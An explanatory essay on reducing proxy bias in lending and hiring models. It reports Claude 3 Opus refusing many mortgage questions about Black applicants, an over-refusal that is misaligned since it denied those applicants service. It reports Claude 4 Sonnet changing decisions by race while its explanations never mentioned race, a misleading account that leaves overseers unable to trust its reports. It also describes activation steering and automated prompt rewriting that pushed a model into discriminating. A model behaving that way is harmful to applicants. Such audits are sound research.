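A lender whose model penalizes South too heavily can hide the neighborhood field, alter it so that it reveals less about an applicant's group, tell the model to be fair, or edit the numbers inside the model. Most tests of these remedies have tried to eliminate the influence of race or sex, which should be zero. A neighborhood may deserve some weight, so a remedy can also remove too much of its influence.

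### Hiding the field

If the lender deletes the neighborhood from every application, the model can't use it. But the lender also loses any information the neighborhood gave about repayment, and the model may rely more on other fields that correlate with the group.

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender from real applications for teaching jobs. Differences in pass rates between groups hardly changed, and the models could still infer applicants' race and gender accurately. The groups' qualifications may have differed, so the clues may not have caused the gaps, and the result doesn't prove that masking failed. But it does show that an employer can't count on masking to close a gap.

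Masking names also defeats a common kind of audit, which tests a model by swapping names. If the model never receives the names, swapping them has no effect, even if the model penalizes the same people for something else on their resumes.

### Adjusting the field

Sharma proposes modifying a field instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. Suppose the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment, but only older people have very long histories. A lender could cap the field at 20 years. It would then no longer single out older applicants, but the lender could still distinguish a two-year history from a ten-year one.

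Sharma's method learns a correction of this kind from data. A program *g* looks at an applicant's other fields, *X*, and produces a number to add to the suspect field, *x*. Training looks for the *g* that minimizes

L(*g*) = D(*x* + *g*(*X*), *Z*) + λ × ‖*g*(*X*)‖

where *Z* is group membership. D measures how strongly the most revealing part of the adjusted field points to the group, and ‖*g*(*X*)‖ is the overall size of the corrections. The weight λ sets the balance between them. A large λ keeps the field close to the original, while a small one removes more of its proxy capacity. The lender needs data on group membership to train *g*, but not to decide on a new application.

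Sharma tested the method on 2018 census records from California, using a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Low education predicted lower earnings, but it also predicted membership in the census category "some other race alone", which made up about 12% of the data. The last column uses AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen person who earns less.

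| Version of the education field | Highest group share in any part of the field | Gain in AUC compared with deleting the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

With λ at 0.05, the field kept about 77% of its value and revealed little about the group. Adding noise destroyed most of the field's value, and the field was still informative about the group. In simulated data, the method cut the proxy capacity of the fields the test had flagged by roughly half or more. When those fields were strong predictors, they kept 68% to 90% of their value.

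The census example had little value to preserve, since the whole field added only about 0.01 to the AUC. A more serious problem is that the final model also takes the other fields as input. If it is flexible enough to work out *g* from them, it can subtract the correction and recover the original field. The method could then pass Sharma's test, which is applied to one field at a time, without changing what the model can learn about anyone's group. Sharma reports proxy capacity and accuracy but not whether the gap in outcomes narrowed, so the results don't rule this out.

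The method also adjusts numerical inputs, but a language model takes text as input. Sharma suggests rewriting text that reveals the group, for example by turning dialect into standard English, but hasn't tested this. Rewriting would mean judging applicants on words they didn't write. Sharma also leaves open whether the law permits using group data to train the adjustment.

### Telling the model to be fair

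Telling a model not to be biased takes almost no effort, and the first results from mortgage lending were encouraging. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real loan applications, each in six versions that varied the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. When the researchers put the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell to 0.14 percentage points.

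A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), reports that telling the model to comply with fair lending laws worked less well, closing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. The "no bias" sentence also lowered the rates recommended for white applicants by about 0.11 points and made rates slightly less sensitive to credit scores, and a lender might not want either change.

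These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a real lender's prompt rarely would. When Bowen and colleagues signaled race through names instead, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. They also compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state, which is closer to the choice between North and South. Applicants from the city with more Black residents were given interest rates 0.06 points higher, but approval rates did not clearly differ. They tried the instruction only on the prompts that stated race, so its effect on the gap between cities is unknown.

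Anti-bias instructions did worse in a more realistic hiring test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, put different names on real IT resumes and asked models whom to interview. With a simple prompt, four anti-bias instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in the prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

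The gap disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The bias was not visible in the written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but it never mentioned race or sex in its explanations.

The gaps in this study favored Black and female candidates, whereas those in the mortgage study favored white applicants. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A fairness instruction that works in a short test prompt may stop working when someone adds a page about company culture.

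### Editing the model's representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. From invented scenarios that differed in a person's race or sex, they found a direction for each trait, much as Fuentes and Mueller found one for expertise. While the model read a resume, they moved every representation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

new representation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) × *u*

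Here *v* is the original representation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is how far *v* lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose the average is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, which makes *b* 3. Resumes at 3.8 and 2.1 both end up at 3, so the model can no longer distinguish them along that direction.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced the names with a less direct clue, a line about membership in the alumni network of Howard, Morehouse, Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. Because the direction used in the edit came from unrelated scenarios about race, the models were probably responding at least partly to race, and not only to the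 colleges' reputations.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Where there was little bias to begin with, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. To make the edit, a company also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which it doesn't have if it rents a closed model from a developer.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) used a related method on five open models that recommended mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. They found a direction for race and added or subtracted a multiple of it, which reduced racial gaps by 33% on average and by about 70% in the best cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average difference in interest rates fell from 0.32 points to about 0.10 when the application stated race. When the application instead named a university, Howard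 or Brigham Young, the difference fell from 0.16 to 0.07. The university comparison mixes race with religion, because nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

A lender should expect smaller reductions than these. Cook and Kazinnik tried a range of strengths on one set of applications and reported the one that left the smallest gap on that set. A different strength may be best for other applications. They write that the method didn't impair the models' overall performance, but their results tables show only the gap, not whether the new rates still matched each borrower's risk.

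Their method also has a legal problem that Karvonen and Marks' doesn't. They corrected only white applicants' applications or only Black applicants', whichever worked better. A lender using this method would have to know each applicant's race and treat the application differently because of it.

Even a model that needs no correction may not stay fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people, and found no gap in approvals. Yet they could reverse almost all of the model's decisions by taking the difference between its internal representations of the two groups, multiplying it by up to 40, and adding it back into the middle layers. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and Qwen2.5 showed the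 opposite pattern. No ordinary application would have such an extreme effect. More worryingly, a second language model rewrote the prompt, without ever asking for biased decisions, until Gemma disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names. An employer or lender that changes its prompt therefore can't rely on an audit of the old one.

### From race to neighborhoods

These studies of language models varied clues such as stated race, names, colleges or cities. None varied neighborhoods within a city or occupations, so their results may not apply to either. If a model prefers North because the name sounds pleasant, telling it to ignore race does not address the cause of that preference. Removing its representation of race may not help either.

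A more suitable instruction would name the outcome and supply the evidence. When Wu and Xiao stated in the prompt how much each field should count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the weights exactly. But a lender that knows the right weights can apply them with a simple formula instead of a language model. It could then use the model only for what a formula can't handle, such as summarizing a letter about a missed payment.

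### Correcting too far

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) that the preference for women and minority candidates comes from post-training meant to remove the opposite bias, though they say the cause is unclear. Karvonen and Marks tested another explanation, that the preference came from passages encouraging diversity on the careers page they had used, but deleting those passages made little difference.

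The direction of a model's bias depends on the task. A company that assumes its model is biased against Black applicants and corrects for this without measuring first could widen a gap that already favors them.

The law also limits how a company may correct a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, Black candidates had passed New Haven's firefighter promotion exams at little more than half the white rate. The Supreme Court accepted that this was enough to begin a disparate impact case, but not enough to justify throwing out the results. The city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a case, either because the exams weren't related to the job or because it had refused an equally good alternative. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

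The Civil Rights Act of 1991 separately forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't add five points to every score in group B. Discarding a shortlist after seeing its racial makeup looks a lot like what New Haven did, while comparing several prompts before using any of them looks more like designing a fair exam. Karvonen and Marks' edit falls between the two, because it applies the same formula to everyone but uses data about race to build it.

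People disagree about whether a company may choose a version because it narrows the gap. Supporters point out that nobody has a right to be judged by the first prompt an engineer wrote, and that the new version applies the same rule to everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel, as described earlier, would call the choice intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Opponents can add that a company able to try hundreds of versions in a day could continue until the groups' results matched, and so meet an unwritten quota.

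Some changes don't depend on that dispute. If the evidence supports a 10-point preference for North and the model gives it 30, reducing the preference to 10 corrects a mistake. The lender would have reason to do this even if groups A and B were spread evenly across the city, and it lowers the group gap from about 15 points to 5. The two sides disagree about reducing the preference further, from 10 points to zero. That would close the rest of the gap but discard accurate information, and the main reason to do it would be the gap itself.

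### When someone asks which neighborhood is safer

A chatbot that gets this question can refuse, give a ranking, or answer with a measure and its source.

Refusing to answer avoids repeating a stereotype, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose an apartment. Refusal rates can also differ by group. Bowen and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every mortgage question about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. It often objected that lending decisions shouldn't consider race, so an attempt to avoid discrimination in effect gave Black applicants worse service.

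A ranking alone is useful if it is right, but the user can't tell what it is based on. Nguyen and Lin found that such ratings were lower for Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles, even after accounting for crime and income, and that giving the model crime figures didn't fix this.

The better answer reports the figures instead of turning them into a score. For example, a chatbot with access to police data could reply that North had four recorded robberies and assaults per 1,000 residents last year and South had six, that most of those in South happened near the train station, and that people don't report every crime. The user can then decide whether the difference matters. This answer is longer, and its accuracy depends on the data. A chatbot that can't find any data should say so instead of inventing a measure.

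The chatbot should treat "Which job is more valuable?" the same way, though people also disagree about what "valuable" means. A nurse may earn less than a software engineer and be harder to replace. The chatbot can compare pay, shortages or survey results, but should say which one it is using. If someone asks which neighborhood has uglier people, the chatbot should decline to rank them because there is no sensible measure.

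In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be fair by default, to use the same criteria when rating two things, and not to let someone's demographic group change the answer to an objective question. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists fairness among the values Claude should weigh and tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed. Neither document determines how much a neighborhood should count in a loan decision, because a model can use the same criteria for everyone and still give one criterion far too much weight.

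### Auditing one lender

Suppose the lender makes mortgages. American mortgage lenders record applicants' race for later checks but may not use it in their decisions, so this lender can calculate gaps between racial groups without guessing race from surnames. It has 2,000 past loans with known outcomes. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier example.

1. The lender defines the outcome as repaying on schedule for three years. It then fixes everything that could affect the answers: the model version, the full prompt (including any text about the company), the approval cutoff, and whether the model reasons first.

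2. It checks which fields reveal the group, one at a time and then together. Living in South raises the odds that an applicant belongs to group B by a factor of 2.85, so the neighborhood needs a closer look.

3. It runs each application twice, once with an address in North and once with an address in South, and leaves everything else unchanged. The approval rate is 30 points higher with the address in North.

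4. It estimates from the repayment records how much the neighborhood should count, comparing applicants of the same group with similar incomes and debts. The records support 10 points. Because they cover only people who got loans, the lender also approves a small random sample of applicants whom it would normally reject, and updates the estimate as they repay or default.

5. It tries other versions on half of the past loans and confirms the best one on the other half, so that it doesn't pick a version that did well by luck.

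| Version | Effect of an address in North | Correct predictions | Group gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current prompt | 30 points | 80.0% | 15.2 points |
| Prompt that defines the task as predicting repayment | 22 points | 81.0% | 11.1 points |
| Same, with each neighborhood's name replaced by its repayment record | 12 points | 81.2% | 6.1 points |

6. It adopts the last version and writes down why: the neighborhood now counts for about as much as the records support, and the predictions are no worse. That reason would hold whatever the racial makeup of the two neighborhoods.

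7. It compares real approvals by group every month, and repeats the swaps whenever someone edits the prompt, changes the cutoff or installs a new version of the model.
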